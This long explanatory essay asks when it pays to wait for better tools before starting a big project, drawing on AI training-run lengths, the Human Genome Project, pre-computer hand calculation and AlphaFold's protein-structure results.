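Adding chips to a run in progress weakens the case for short runs, because it removes one reason to wait before starting. The gain could be large, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Labs also save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume after a crash. As readers noted in the comments on *The longest training run*, a lab can sometimes load a checkpoint onto new hardware or continue with a better training method without losing its earlier work.

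One commenter objected that this is harder than it sounds. New chips differ in memory and in the number formats they handle well, so the best size and shape for a model change too. A checkpoint can also carry hidden faults. When training of the image generator BigGAN broke down, researchers resumed from a checkpoint thousands of steps earlier, but it eventually broke down again. The comments on *The longest training run* also mention OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI changed its design throughout training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20 percent of the training and beat the old one in 98 percent of games. It needed less training partly because OpenAI had already found a good design during the long first run.

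The disadvantage of releasing late probably does more to keep runs short. Epoch's model omits this disadvantage because its release date is fixed. Suppose instead that a company has a fixed set of chips, starts training now, and wants its model to be as far ahead of its rivals as possible at release. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and multiplying a run's computation by some factor added 0.168 points times the natural logarithm of that factor. After *L* years of training, continuing therefore adds 0.168/*L* points a year. This rate falls to 0.55 after roughly 0.31 years, or 3.7 months. After that, rival models improve faster than the one still in training.

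The 3.7-month figure is also 1/*g*, but here *g* is the growth rate of everything that makes rival models better, including their larger clusters. The figures imply that effective computation at the frontier grew about 26-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives tenfold annual growth as a conservative estimate, and at that rate the run should last 5.2 months. At either rate, a company racing its rivals should end its run well before Epoch's 8.6 months.

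The little public information about the largest runs fits this better than it fits the longer limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, for 90 to 100 days. In November 2026, gw remarked in passing on a forum that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. Those estimates are guesses, and companies rarely publish the real figures. They also conflict with the trend Epoch AI found in 38 large language models released after 2020, whose training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch expected frontier runs to reach its limit around May 2027, which would put them at about seven months by late 2026. If the estimates gw mentions are right, the longest runs have hardly lengthened since GPT-4.

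Even an accurate figure for the final run would leave out most of the work behind a model. Before that run, companies test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. AI companies are therefore rarely idle before a run, and some of the better methods that make a later start worthwhile come from their own experiments.

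## Projects that can change tools midway

Unlike a starship, a research project can usually adopt a better tool when one appears. If changing tools takes no extra time or money and the team keeps all its earlier work, waiting to start never makes the project finish sooner.

To see why, measure the job in years of work at today's speed, so that it contains *N* units of work. Let *c* stand for the waiting threshold, *h*/ln 2. After *t* years the newest tool is *e*^(*t*/*c*) times as fast as today's, which is another way of writing 2^(*t*/*h*). By year *T*, a team that starts now and always uses the newest tool will have done

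*c* × (*e*^(*T*/*c*) − 1)

units of work. The team finishes when this equals *N*, so

*T* = *c* × ln(1 + *N*/*c*)

In Heller's example, where *N* is 100 and speed doubles every 15 years, *c* is 21.6 and the team finishes in 37.4 years. A team that waits for the best starting date and then keeps one tool finishes in 54.8 years. If a team with free tool changes waits *s* years before starting, the 1 in the formula becomes *e*^(*s*/*c*), which gives the results below.

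| Start (years from now) | Finish (years from now) | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 46.6 | 16.6 |
| 40 | 51.8 | 11.8 |

Starting ten years later delays completion by about two years and saves about eight years of work. The delay is short because the early starters finish only 13 percent of the job in their first ten years, and the same amount of work takes little more than two years with the tools of year 37.

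Each year of waiting delays the finish by less than a year, so the team has to choose between finishing earlier and doing less work. Suppose again that the team minds a year of work as much as a year of delay. It should then start in year 33.1, the same date the starship should leave. It works for 15 years, one doubling time, and finishes in year 48.

### What it costs to change tools

Changing tools usually adds work. If results from the old tool are too rough to combine with the new ones, the team has to redo them. Staff also have to learn the new method.

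Equipment and contracts also tie a project to its old tools. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe how American DNA sequencing laboratories spread the price of a machine over three years in their accounts. A laboratory that replaced a machine after one year still had two-thirds of its price to write off. They also explain that the laboratories' funder avoided ordinary contracts, which fix the product at the outset, because the technology was changing too fast for anyone to specify purchases in advance.

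Old data can be a burden too. In 1987, staff at the two main DNA databases still typed in more than half of the new data from printed pages, according to the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). Typing was slow and introduced errors, and both databases had a backlog.

The best plan depends on the size of such costs. Suppose that in Heller's example each change of tools stops all work for a fixed time while the team installs the newest tool and learns to use it. The table shows the plan that finishes earliest.

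| Length of each stop | Best plan | Finish (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start now, always use the newest tool | 37.4 |
| One year | Start now, change about every seven years | 43.0 |
| Five years | Start now, change twice | 50.8 |
| Eight years or more | Wait 33.1 years, never change | 54.8 |

If stopping to change tools takes about eight years or more, changing them gains nothing, and the wait calculation applies in full. It also applies if each change forces the team to start over.

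If a team will change tools on a set date, it gets the most work done by then by starting one waiting threshold before that date, as in Epoch's calculation for a training run with a fixed release date. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only if the team would otherwise have to keep its first tool for longer than that. Suppose the team in Heller's example can change tools only once, at no cost. It finishes 47.5 years from now at best if it starts immediately, but if it waits 11.5 years it can finish 46.8 years from now, while working for far less time.

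### Maps before mass sequencing

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a publicly funded international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. Its planners expected to change tools midway, so they put off most of the reading until they had better ones.

In 1987 a skilled worker could read between 50,000 and 100,000 bases a year, for one to two dollars each. The National Research Council calculated that at the faster rate, sequencing the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. Its committee considered starting at once in one or a few large centers, but judged the methods too slow and expensive. It also considered making no special effort, but expected that nobody would then have the sequence within 20 years, if ever. The committee therefore didn't assume that the tools would improve at the same rate with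 or without the project.

It recommended instead that large-scale sequencing "should be deferred until technical improvements make this effort appropriate", and that work on better methods begin immediately. Laboratories would try to read stretches of about a million bases, when the longest stretch of human DNA anyone had read was 150,000. Each new method was to improve speed or efficiency five- to tenfold.

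Mapping, unlike sequencing, was to start at full scale. A genome map records the positions of known markers along the chromosomes, so researchers looking for a gene can tell roughly where it lies. The committee expected the maps to pay for themselves quickly, because laboratories would no longer have to search the whole genome for each gene. According to Time's *The Gene Hunt*, the committee's report turned opinion in the project's favor, and the choice that fall of James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, as director silenced most of the remaining critics.

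The order of work also protected the project against cancellation. Congress was considering the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, at the same time, and canceled it in 1993. Jordan helped set up the genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the American part of the project with the Department of Energy. In *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*, Jordan recalls telling officials that the genome project needed no expensive machine before it could produce results, and that even incomplete maps would be useful.

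In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the NIH and U.S. Department of Energy set goals for the first five years of the Human Genome Project. Laboratories were to develop methods that could read DNA for 50 cents a base, but read only ten million bases of human DNA, a three-hundredth of the genome. The whole project was expected to cost $200 million a year for about 15 years, or about $3 billion, which is as much as the reading alone would have cost at 1987 prices.

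### New markers and new machines

The first major change of tools came during the mapping. Early maps used markers called RFLPs, which were slow and laborious to use. The first complete map, in 1987, had 403 of them. By 1991, people had begun to doubt that the project would reach its mapping goal, and the NIH started a stopgap effort to build a coarser map. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recount in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that a new kind of marker, the microsatellite, soon overtook that effort. Most of the field abandoned RFLPs, and in 1994 the French laboratory Généthon published a map of 2,066 microsatellites. The project exceeded its mapping goal that September.

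This change was easy because laboratories could test for microsatellites with a common technique and share them easily. Earlier work also remained useful, since the next map combined 3,617 microsatellites with more than two thousand genes and other markers. Some researchers, though, had to give up methods they had used for years.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how the Human Genome Project turned from mapping the genome to sequencing it in 1996. That year, its laboratories agreed to put new sequences into public databases every day. The sequencing chemistry had hardly changed since the 1970s. Technicians made copies of a piece of DNA that ended at different letters, sorted the copies by length and read off the order. But almost everything else had improved, including the enzymes, dyes and software. Toward the end of the decade, machines that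 sorted the copies in thin tubes called capillaries began to replace slabs of gel and needed much less human attention.

By October 1998 the large centers had brought the cost down to about 50 cents a base, the target set in 1990, but they had finished only about 6 percent of the genome.

### Celera's late entry

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome. Celera started eight years after the public project and used the new capillary sequencing machines from the beginning. It could also download everything the public laboratories had sequenced, and its published genome combined their data with its own.

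That October, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001. Four months later it made the draft's deadline earlier still. At a meeting in Houston, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, proposed finishing the draft by the spring of 2000 (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, *The Human Genome Project*, 2003). Less than 15 percent of the genome had been sequenced by then. The centers would have to increase their output tenfold within months, although earlier attempts to increase it more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed.

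The new machines made this harder at first. They had just gone into production and worked poorly at large scale for several months, when the project had little more than a year to finish its draft. By January 2000, though, twenty centers were together reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock. At that rate they read the equivalent of the whole genome every 35 days, although they had to read each stretch several times. Richard Wilson, whose laboratory at Washington University was one of the largest, recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event* that the lab could barely read 100,000 bases a year in 1989.

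The public project and Celera announced their drafts together on June 26, 2000, and published them in February 2001. The public laboratories then spent two more years filling gaps and correcting errors. In April 2003 they completed a sequence of 2.85 billion bases with 341 gaps, more than two years ahead of the original schedule.

### Did the public project change its method?

Shotgun sequencing was a standard technique long before Celera existed, which undercuts one popular account that Celera forced the public project to switch to it. In this technique, a laboratory breaks DNA into random fragments, reads them and uses a computer to fit the overlapping pieces together. The National Research Council described it in 1988 as one of three ways to break up a long piece of DNA, and noted that large projects often mixed all three.

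The public laboratories first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew from the maps, then used the shotgun method on each piece. Celera used the method on the whole genome at once. This avoided the mapping step but made reassembling the sequence by computer much harder, because human DNA contains many repeated stretches.

Celera's entry led the public project to work faster, but the project kept its basic method after the meeting in Houston. Collins and colleagues list the supply of mapped pieces among the main difficulties of the faster schedule, so the laboratories still depended on them. The project did change its machines and the order of its work. It produced a rough version of the whole genome before finishing most of the parts, so that other researchers could start looking for genes sooner.

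It is harder to say how much of the acceleration was due to Celera. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits the competition with a large increase in resources. Collins and colleagues, who ran the public project and had reason to play down their rival, point out that leading scientists on the project had called for a much faster pace since the mid-1990s. They also say the necessary technical advances had been made by the time of the Houston meeting.

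The budget supports both accounts. The American genome institute's spending on its sequencing centers rose from $71 million in 1998 to $130 million in 1999, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures for each center. But it had already grown from $23 million in 1996 to $42 million in 1997, before there was any competition. Since the new schedules followed within a year of Celera's founding, the company probably influenced when the final push began. The public project could respond quickly because it already had the maps, trained staff and working centers.

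### What the delay saved

The project sequenced more than 85 percent of the genome in roughly the last four of its twelve and a half years, about a third of the total time. A team that works steadily and always uses the newest tool, as in the 100-year example, does only a little over half of its work in the last third. The genome project did far more at the end because it had deliberately put off mass sequencing.

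By November 2002 a finished base cost less than nine cents. At that price the whole sequence would have cost about $260 million, compared with at least $3 billion in 1987. Guyer and colleagues say the cost fell by at least five orders of magnitude, which can't be right. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* gives a higher starting cost, about $10 a base, but even a fall from $10 to nine cents is only about a hundredfold.

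The project as a whole cost far more than the sequencing. *Personalised Medicine* puts the total at $2.7 billion, including the maps, the genomes of other species, the development of new methods and research on ethics. The microarray article counts more than $3.8 billion in federal grants and contracts between 1988 and 2003. Part of the money went into making sequencing cheaper, which offsets some of the savings.

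A rough calculation suggests that putting off mass sequencing made the genome cheaper but later. Suppose the price of sequencing a base had fallen steadily from one dollar in 1987 to nine cents fifteen years later, so that the number of bases a dollar bought doubled every 4.3 years. A program that spent $200 million a year on sequencing alone, and could change tools freely, would have finished in less than eight years if it had started in 1987, at a cost of about $1.5 billion. If it had started in 1996, it would have finished about four years later than with the 1987 start, but spent only about $560 million.

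The real price fell unevenly, from between one and two dollars to about 50 cents in the eleven years to 1998, and then more than fivefold in the next four years, while mass sequencing was under way. If large-scale use drove the price down, an earlier start might have brought cheaper methods sooner. But it might also have locked the laboratories into slow methods and expensive equipment, as the committee feared in 1988.

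Waiting a few more years would have saved much more on the machines. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $54 million in March 2003 and less than $350,000 in October 2008, after a new generation of machines had come into use. But these figures leave out the work of assembling a genome for the first time. The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, and researchers put the fragments in order by comparing them with the human sequence the project had already finished.

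## What survived of calculation by hand after electronic computers

The planners of the Human Genome Project could put off most of the sequencing because they expected better machines within a few years. People who did long calculations by hand in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had no such prospect. Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s and could soon repeat years of this work in hours, so most of the hand-calculated results lost their value. The methods, error checks and skills developed for the work stayed useful. Some of the results had also served their purpose long before a computer could have produced them.

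### Shanks's 707 digits of pi

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the northeast of England, began calculating pi in 1850. He used a formula that John Machin had discovered in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of an endless series, arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − …, whose terms shrink quickly when *x* is small. Hayes (2014) reconstructed Shanks's calculation in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*. Shanks worked out 506 terms of the first series, each to 709 decimal places. Half of those terms, written out for a single addition, would cover a sheet of paper two meters wide and one meter high. According to MacTutor's *William Shanks*, he calculated new digits all morning and checked them all afternoon.

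William Shanks did most of his calculation of pi in little more than two years. He had 530 digits by January 1853 and 607 by that spring. He then stopped for twenty years before extending the result to 707 digits in 1873.

Shanks made the mistakes in the spring of 1853. One of the terms in his calculation of pi is a decimal that repeats every 210 digits, so he could extend it by copying digits he already had. Hayes thinks he skipped a zero while copying. That slip made his value of pi wrong from the 528th decimal place, and he made at least three more mistakes in the next 80 digits. His old teacher, William Rutherford, had independently confirmed the first 440 digits, but the mistakes were all beyond that point. The digits Shanks added in 1873 relied on the faulty ones, so the last 180 of his 707 places are unreliable.

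No one noticed Shanks's error until the 1940s. D. F. Ferguson, of the Royal Naval College, calculated pi with a different formula in 1944 and found that his digits disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place. He checked his own work and the disagreement remained. MacTutor recounts that two Americans, John Wrench and Levi Smith, then repeated the calculation with Machin's formula and confirmed Ferguson's result. Shanks's first 527 digits helped Ferguson by giving him something to compare his own with.

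In 1949 the ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the US Army, calculated 2,037 digits of pi. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 50-Year-Old 4040 CPU Optimized, Battles ENIAC in Pi-2035 Calculation Race* gives the time as 70 hours, though it counts 2,035 digits. With Machin's formula, twice as many digits need about twice as many terms, each twice as long, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By that rule, ENIAC would have needed between eight and nine hours for Shanks's 707 digits.

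According to Reitwiesner's *An ENIAC Determination of π and e* (1950, reprinted 2004), ENIAC calculated digits of pi and *e* because the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how random they are. Metropolis, Reitwiesner and von Neumann then tested the digits in *Statistical treatment of values of first 2,000 decimal digits* (1950). Augustus De Morgan had already tried a similar test on 608 of Shanks's digits, and found only 44 sevens where he would have expected about 61. But about 80 of the digits he counted came after Shanks's first mistake.

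Shanks wrote that the result would add almost nothing to his fame as a mathematician, and that he wanted to fill his spare time with something original that didn't take much thought. The digits had little mathematical value even before ENIAC, but someone who calculates as a pastime has no reason to wait for a machine that saves the labor.

### Delaunay's theory of the Moon

The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent twenty years on a more useful problem, predicting where the Moon will be. Navigators and astronomers both needed the answer. The Earth and the Sun both pull on the Moon, and no simple exact formula describes its path, so astronomers approximated it with long sums of sines and cosines, adding terms to improve accuracy.

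Some astronomers put measured numbers into the equations early, which made the algebra easier. Delaunay kept every quantity as a letter until the end. Olley points out in *A task that exceeded the technology* that anyone with a better measurement could put it straight into Delaunay's finished formulas, whereas the other kind of theory had to be derived again. Delaunay's two volumes, published in 1860 and 1867, came to 1,800 pages.

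He had no reason to wait for better tools. Postponing a twenty-year job brings an earlier finish only if the tools double in speed in less than about 14 years (20 × 0.693), and algebra by hand was not speeding up nearly that fast.

Cayley wrote in *Note on the Lunar Theory* in 1892 that there was little hope of anyone verifying Delaunay's results. He expected verifying them to take more work than deriving them had, but he could imagine reducing the job to a routine for "ordinary computers", meaning people.

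In 1970 a team at Boeing's research laboratories did the algebra by machine. Deprit, Henrard and Rom (1971), in *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, proposed 101 corrections to Delaunay's formulas. They found mistakes in 38 of the 460 sine terms in the formula for the Moon's longitude and 35 of the 423 in the formula for its latitude. The formula for its distance had none. The team called the errors "relatively very few", which seems fair for twenty years of algebra by one person.

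Delaunay made more than the single mistake described in a popular version of the story, which seems to refer to an intermediate expression where the Boeing team found one faulty addition. The team's 101 corrections also leave out the smallest terms he calculated for the longitude, those of the eighth and ninth order. The astronomer Henri Andoyer had reported in 1901 that most of these were wrong, and the team's spot checks supported this. Delaunay had partly guessed such terms by extending the pattern of earlier ones. He had also saved work by treating some quantities as smaller than they were, so his latitude formula was missing 164 contributions.

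In *CAMAL*, Fitch cites a claim that in 1970 a computer took only 30 seconds over the first stage of a Delaunay-style calculation, working out the energy of the Moon's motion to the sixth order. But the Boeing team still needed Delaunay's printed results to test their own program. They compared the two sets of results term by term, because a mathematical check would have required another major effort in programming and computing. Delaunay's formulas were also still in use for the outer moons of Jupiter and for spacecraft orbiting the Moon.

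Delaunay's variables also remained in use. In 1959 the astronomer Dirk Brouwer used them to describe the orbits of artificial satellites, and common software for predicting satellite positions still relied on his solution sixty years later.

### From Delaunay to the Apollo missions

A better method of calculating by hand overtook Delaunay's theory long before computers did. Nobody had a full set of predictions from Delaunay's theory until 1911, and by then Ernest Brown, a British mathematician and astronomer, had published a more accurate theory that had taken him 14 years. Brown followed an idea of the American astronomer George William Hill, who had seen that methods like Delaunay's took the most extra time because their series converged very slowly in one quantity, the ratio between the Sun's apparent motion and the Moon's. Hill put in a number for that quantity at the start and could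 keep the other quantities as letters.

Even with Brown's tables, which appeared in 1919, two people could only just calculate the Moon's position twice a day, about as fast as the Moon was moving. In the following years Leslie Comrie, who supervised the British tables, moved much of this work to punched-card machines. In 1948 an IBM calculator used the equations from Brown's full theory, by then forty years old, without the shortcuts in his tables. It produced a position in eight minutes instead of several hours.

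According to *Historical Reflections on the Work of IAU Commission 4 (Ephemerides)* (2015), the Apollo missions used lunar positions based on Brown's theory. Numerical integration, in which a computer starts from a known position and works out the motion in many small steps, later proved more accurate. Astronomers had seldom used it by hand because it takes so much arithmetic. The American and British almanacs changed to it in 1984, more than seventy years after Brown finished his theory. If astronomers had waited for the computer, navigators would have gone without his predictions for decades.

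Wallace Eckert, who ran the 1948 calculation for IBM, was Brown's doctoral student. Brown had surveyed the history of lunar theory and knew of a method that George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had tried in the nineteenth century. Airy gave it up after finding an error in his work. The method was to put an approximate theory into the equations of motion, measure how far the two sides differed, and use the differences to correct the theory.

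Eckert returned to this method in about 1957. It produced more than 3,000 equations with as many unknowns, too many to fit in a computer's memory, so he and his colleague Harry Smith broke them into smaller groups. They solved some of these groups with a technique designed for hand calculation, which deals with the largest errors first. Midway through the work they switched from a modest IBM 650 to faster machines, and their first solution, from the 650, served as an independent check on the later results.

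Eckert's last project went less well. Brown's theory, worked out by hand, had stayed in use for decades, and Eckert wanted to derive all of it again with greater precision. His assistant Sarah Bellesheim continued the work for five years after he died in 1971. The new theory was out of date before it was finished, because other astronomers had meanwhile produced their own by computer, and a comparison showed that Eckert's plan left out significant terms. Martin Gutzwiller, who had taken over supervision, decided not to publish the theory and began another one.

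### The Mathematical Tables Project

Before computers, an engineer who needed the value of a logarithm or a more obscure function looked it up in a printed table. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave jobs to unemployed Americans during the Depression, started a project in New York to calculate such tables. MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* explains that the project struggled to find a mathematician to lead it, because WPA projects had a reputation for failure. Arnold Lowan, a physicist, eventually took the job, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch organized the calculations.

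Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) describes a project in which 450 people started with paper and pencil. Some did not understand negative numbers and most could not divide, so the project split them into groups. One group only added, another subtracted, another multiplied, and a very small group did long division. The mathematicians in charge had advanced degrees but could not get work elsewhere, many because they were women, Jewish, Black or disabled.

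In 1940 the Math Tables Project still employed more than 300 people, half of them using paper and pencil, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Three hundred people working until the WPA closed in 1943 would be about 1,500 person-years. In *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, Grier (1998) counts 28 volumes published in ten years. He also notes that earlier computing groups had mostly relied on well-educated assistants who could work alone.

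Workers who did not know what a number meant could not tell whether it looked wrong, so the project needed checks that did not depend on understanding. Workers could calculate the same value in two ways, or take the differences between neighboring entries in a table. In a table of squares, for example, the entries 100, 121, 144, 169, 196 and 225 differ by 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. If someone writes 170 instead of 169, the differences increase by 2, 3, 0 and 3 instead, and even a clerk who can only subtract will see the mistake. Mary Clem, who had only a high school education, devised a similar test at Iowa State's statistical laboratory by including in each calculation a sum that had to equal zero if everything was right.

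Such checks also suited electronic computers, because they had never depended on the clerks understanding the numbers. When Wrench and Smith recalculated pi, they checked the remainder of every hundred digits on division by a fixed number. Programmers still compare two independent calculations, much as Ferguson did when he used a different formula from Shanks.

During the Second World War the project produced navigation tables for LORAN, a radio system that crews used to find their position, as well as ballistics tables and plans for clearing minefields with bombs. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it also did calculations for the Manhattan Project, although the workers did not know what they were for. All of this work was needed before the war ended, so it could not wait for ENIAC, which the Army had ordered to speed up its artillery tables but which was not finished until late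 1945.

At least one table of this kind took no labor away from other work. According to a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, Army codebreakers who had run out of Japanese messages used their machines to calculate a large statistical table while they waited for new assignments. They did this partly to keep people busy, and the table later proved useful for codebreaking.

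After the war, human computers began to lose their advantage. One of the Tables Project's last large jobs, in 1947, was to find the cheapest healthy diet that could be made from 77 foods. It took about 120 person-days with desk calculators and gave a cost of $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. The job was probably less useful for that figure than as the first large test of the simplex method, which George Dantzig had just invented for finding the best plan among a huge number of possibilities. The method worked, and businesses have since used it on computers to plan refineries, deliveries and airline schedules.

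Staff from the project also moved into the new field. Blanch later worked on numerical methods for computers. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun joined the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and edited its *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*. It came out in 1964 and became one of the most cited reference books in science. ENIAC's first programmers were six women who had calculated artillery tables by hand.

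The formulas in Abramowitz and Stegun's handbook have lasted better than its numerical tables. The successor that NIST published in 2010, in print and online, expands the formulas and leaves out nearly all of the tables, because readers can now get the values from software.

### Richardson's failed weather forecast

Unlike the lunar theories and the tables, Lewis Fry Richardson's weather forecast never produced a useful answer. Richardson, an English physicist, wanted to calculate future weather from the laws of physics. He did much of the work while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, and published it in 1922 in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*.

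Richardson divided the map into squares about 200 kilometers wide and the air above them into five layers. He used equations to calculate how fast conditions were changing in each cell from the wind, pressure and temperature there and in neighboring cells. He tested the method on measurements from the morning of May 20, 1910, and took about six weeks to draw up the calculation forms and work out the change in two columns of air over central Europe. He calculated that the pressure at the ground would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, far more than any real weather system produces, but the actual pressure had barely changed.

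Peter Lynch, an Irish meteorologist who later reconstructed the forecast, found that the equations were essentially sound and that the error came from the starting data. Pressure at the ground depends on the weight of the air above it, which changes when more air flows in than out. Both flows are large and nearly cancel, so small errors in the measured winds can produce a large false difference between them. In the real atmosphere, such an imbalance would set off fast waves that even it out within hours. Richardson calculated the rate of change at one moment and assumed it would continue for six hours. When Lynch smoothed the starting data to remove the false waves and used the same equations, the predicted change fell to less than one hectopascal.

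Lynch could find the fault because Richardson had printed his data and every step of the calculation. Later researchers could have learned only that something had gone wrong if Richardson had printed just the forecast of 145 hectopascals.

A longer forecast would have needed shorter time steps as well as better data. Richardson planned to advance in steps of three hours, but the fast waves travel at roughly 300 meters a second and cross one of his squares in about eleven minutes. In 1928 the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that a calculation of this type breaks down if its steps are too long for the waves it contains. Richardson had already estimated that keeping up with the world's weather would take 64,000 human computers, and shorter steps would have required even more.

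In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, with von Neumann's support, made the first successful forecasts of this kind on ENIAC. They kept Richardson's grid and step-by-step procedure but replaced his equations with a much simpler one that described the air at a single level and left out the fast waves. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. Lynch later ran the same forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second. Richardson lived to see the ENIAC results and called them an enormous advance on his own "single, and quite wrong" result. In the 1960s, when computers were fast enough, weather services returned to equations much closer to his.

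It is hard to say how much later the ENIAC forecasts would have come without Richardson. The Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed calculating the weather from physics in 1904, and Charney's simple equation drew on work by Carl-Gustaf Rossby in the 1930s. But Richardson turned the proposal into a procedure a machine could follow, and his failure gave Charney a specific problem to avoid.

AI weather models have overtaken parts of that procedure. They learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations of physics step by step. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model, AIFS, every day alongside its physics-based one.

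Both models learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly record of the world's weather since 1940. Weather stations, balloons and satellites have never measured the whole atmosphere at once, so ECMWF used a physics-based forecasting model to combine their measurements and fill in the gaps. GraphCast trained on 39 years of this record. AIFS also relies on a physics-based model for each new forecast, because it starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF produces in much the same way. Some newer systems, such as Aardvark Weather, start directly from measurements, but even Aardvark used ERA5 in its training.

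ERA5, ECMWF's record of past weather, is an exception to the rule that calculated numbers soon lose their value. Computers can recalculate the digits of pi at any time, but nobody can go back and measure the wind over the Atlantic in 1979. ECMWF has recalculated the record several times with better models, which was possible only because people took the measurements at the time and kept them.

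## Protein structures: experiments that AlphaFold overtook and depended on

Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold can predict in minutes or hours the kind of protein structure that used to take a laboratory months or years to determine. Like the AI weather models, it learned from decades of earlier measurements, in this case protein structures that laboratories had already determined.

### How laboratories find a structure

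A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Its structure is the position of each atom in that shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Researchers designed the first protease inhibitors, a class of AIDS drugs, after finding the structure of an HIV enzyme, according to Science (2008).

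Researchers can read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene quickly and cheaply, but finding the protein's structure is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, a laboratory puts the gene into microbes, which make large amounts of the protein. The laboratory purifies the protein and tries to get copies of it to line up in a crystal. X-rays fired at the crystal scatter off the atoms and leave a pattern of spots on a detector. A computer can use these spots to calculate a map of the electrons in the protein, and researchers then fit the chain of amino acids into the map. This process can fail at any stage. In 2021 only 35 percent of human proteins had an entry in the public archive of structures, and many entries covered just a fragment of the protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

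Cryo-electron microscopy does not require a crystal. Researchers freeze a thin film of the protein in solution, take electron microscope images of many thousands of copies lying at different angles, and use software to combine the faint images into a three-dimensional map. By 2020 many laboratories preferred this method, though most known structures still came from crystals.

In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues at Yale spent more than two years on the structure of GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008 Joachimiak thought a structure that complex would take about two months. Supporters of the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American program, said the average cost of a structure had fallen from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000. Both the time and cost figures suggest that the tools became twice as good roughly every four years. At that rate,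 waiting makes sense only for jobs that would take more than about six years with current tools. A two-year job like GroEL was therefore worth starting at once, and nobody planning it could have counted on AlphaFold.

### AlphaFold's results in CASP14

Researchers had been trying to predict structures from amino acid sequences for half a century. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them may have already known the structures they were predicting. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and others started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organizers collect about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not made public. Teams predict the structures from the sequences alone, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without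 knowing which team made which prediction.

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains the main score, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and count how many amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of the right place (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The score is the average of the four percentages. For example, a prediction with 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent of its amino acids within those distances scores 81. Random predictions score about 20, and a score of 50 means the overall shape is right. A prediction that scores above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

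At first, predictors did well only when they could copy the known structure of a related protein, and even then they seldom improved on the copy. Scores rose until 2002 and then hardly changed until 2016. The next advance came from comparing related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in the folded protein. By 2018 several teams were using neural networks to estimate the distances between amino acids from these patterns. DeepMind entered for the first time that year and won with the first version of AlphaFold, although it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

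AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 test, CASP14. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next best predictions stayed below 60. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error of 0.96 angstroms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 angstroms). The second-best team's median error was 2.8 angstroms.

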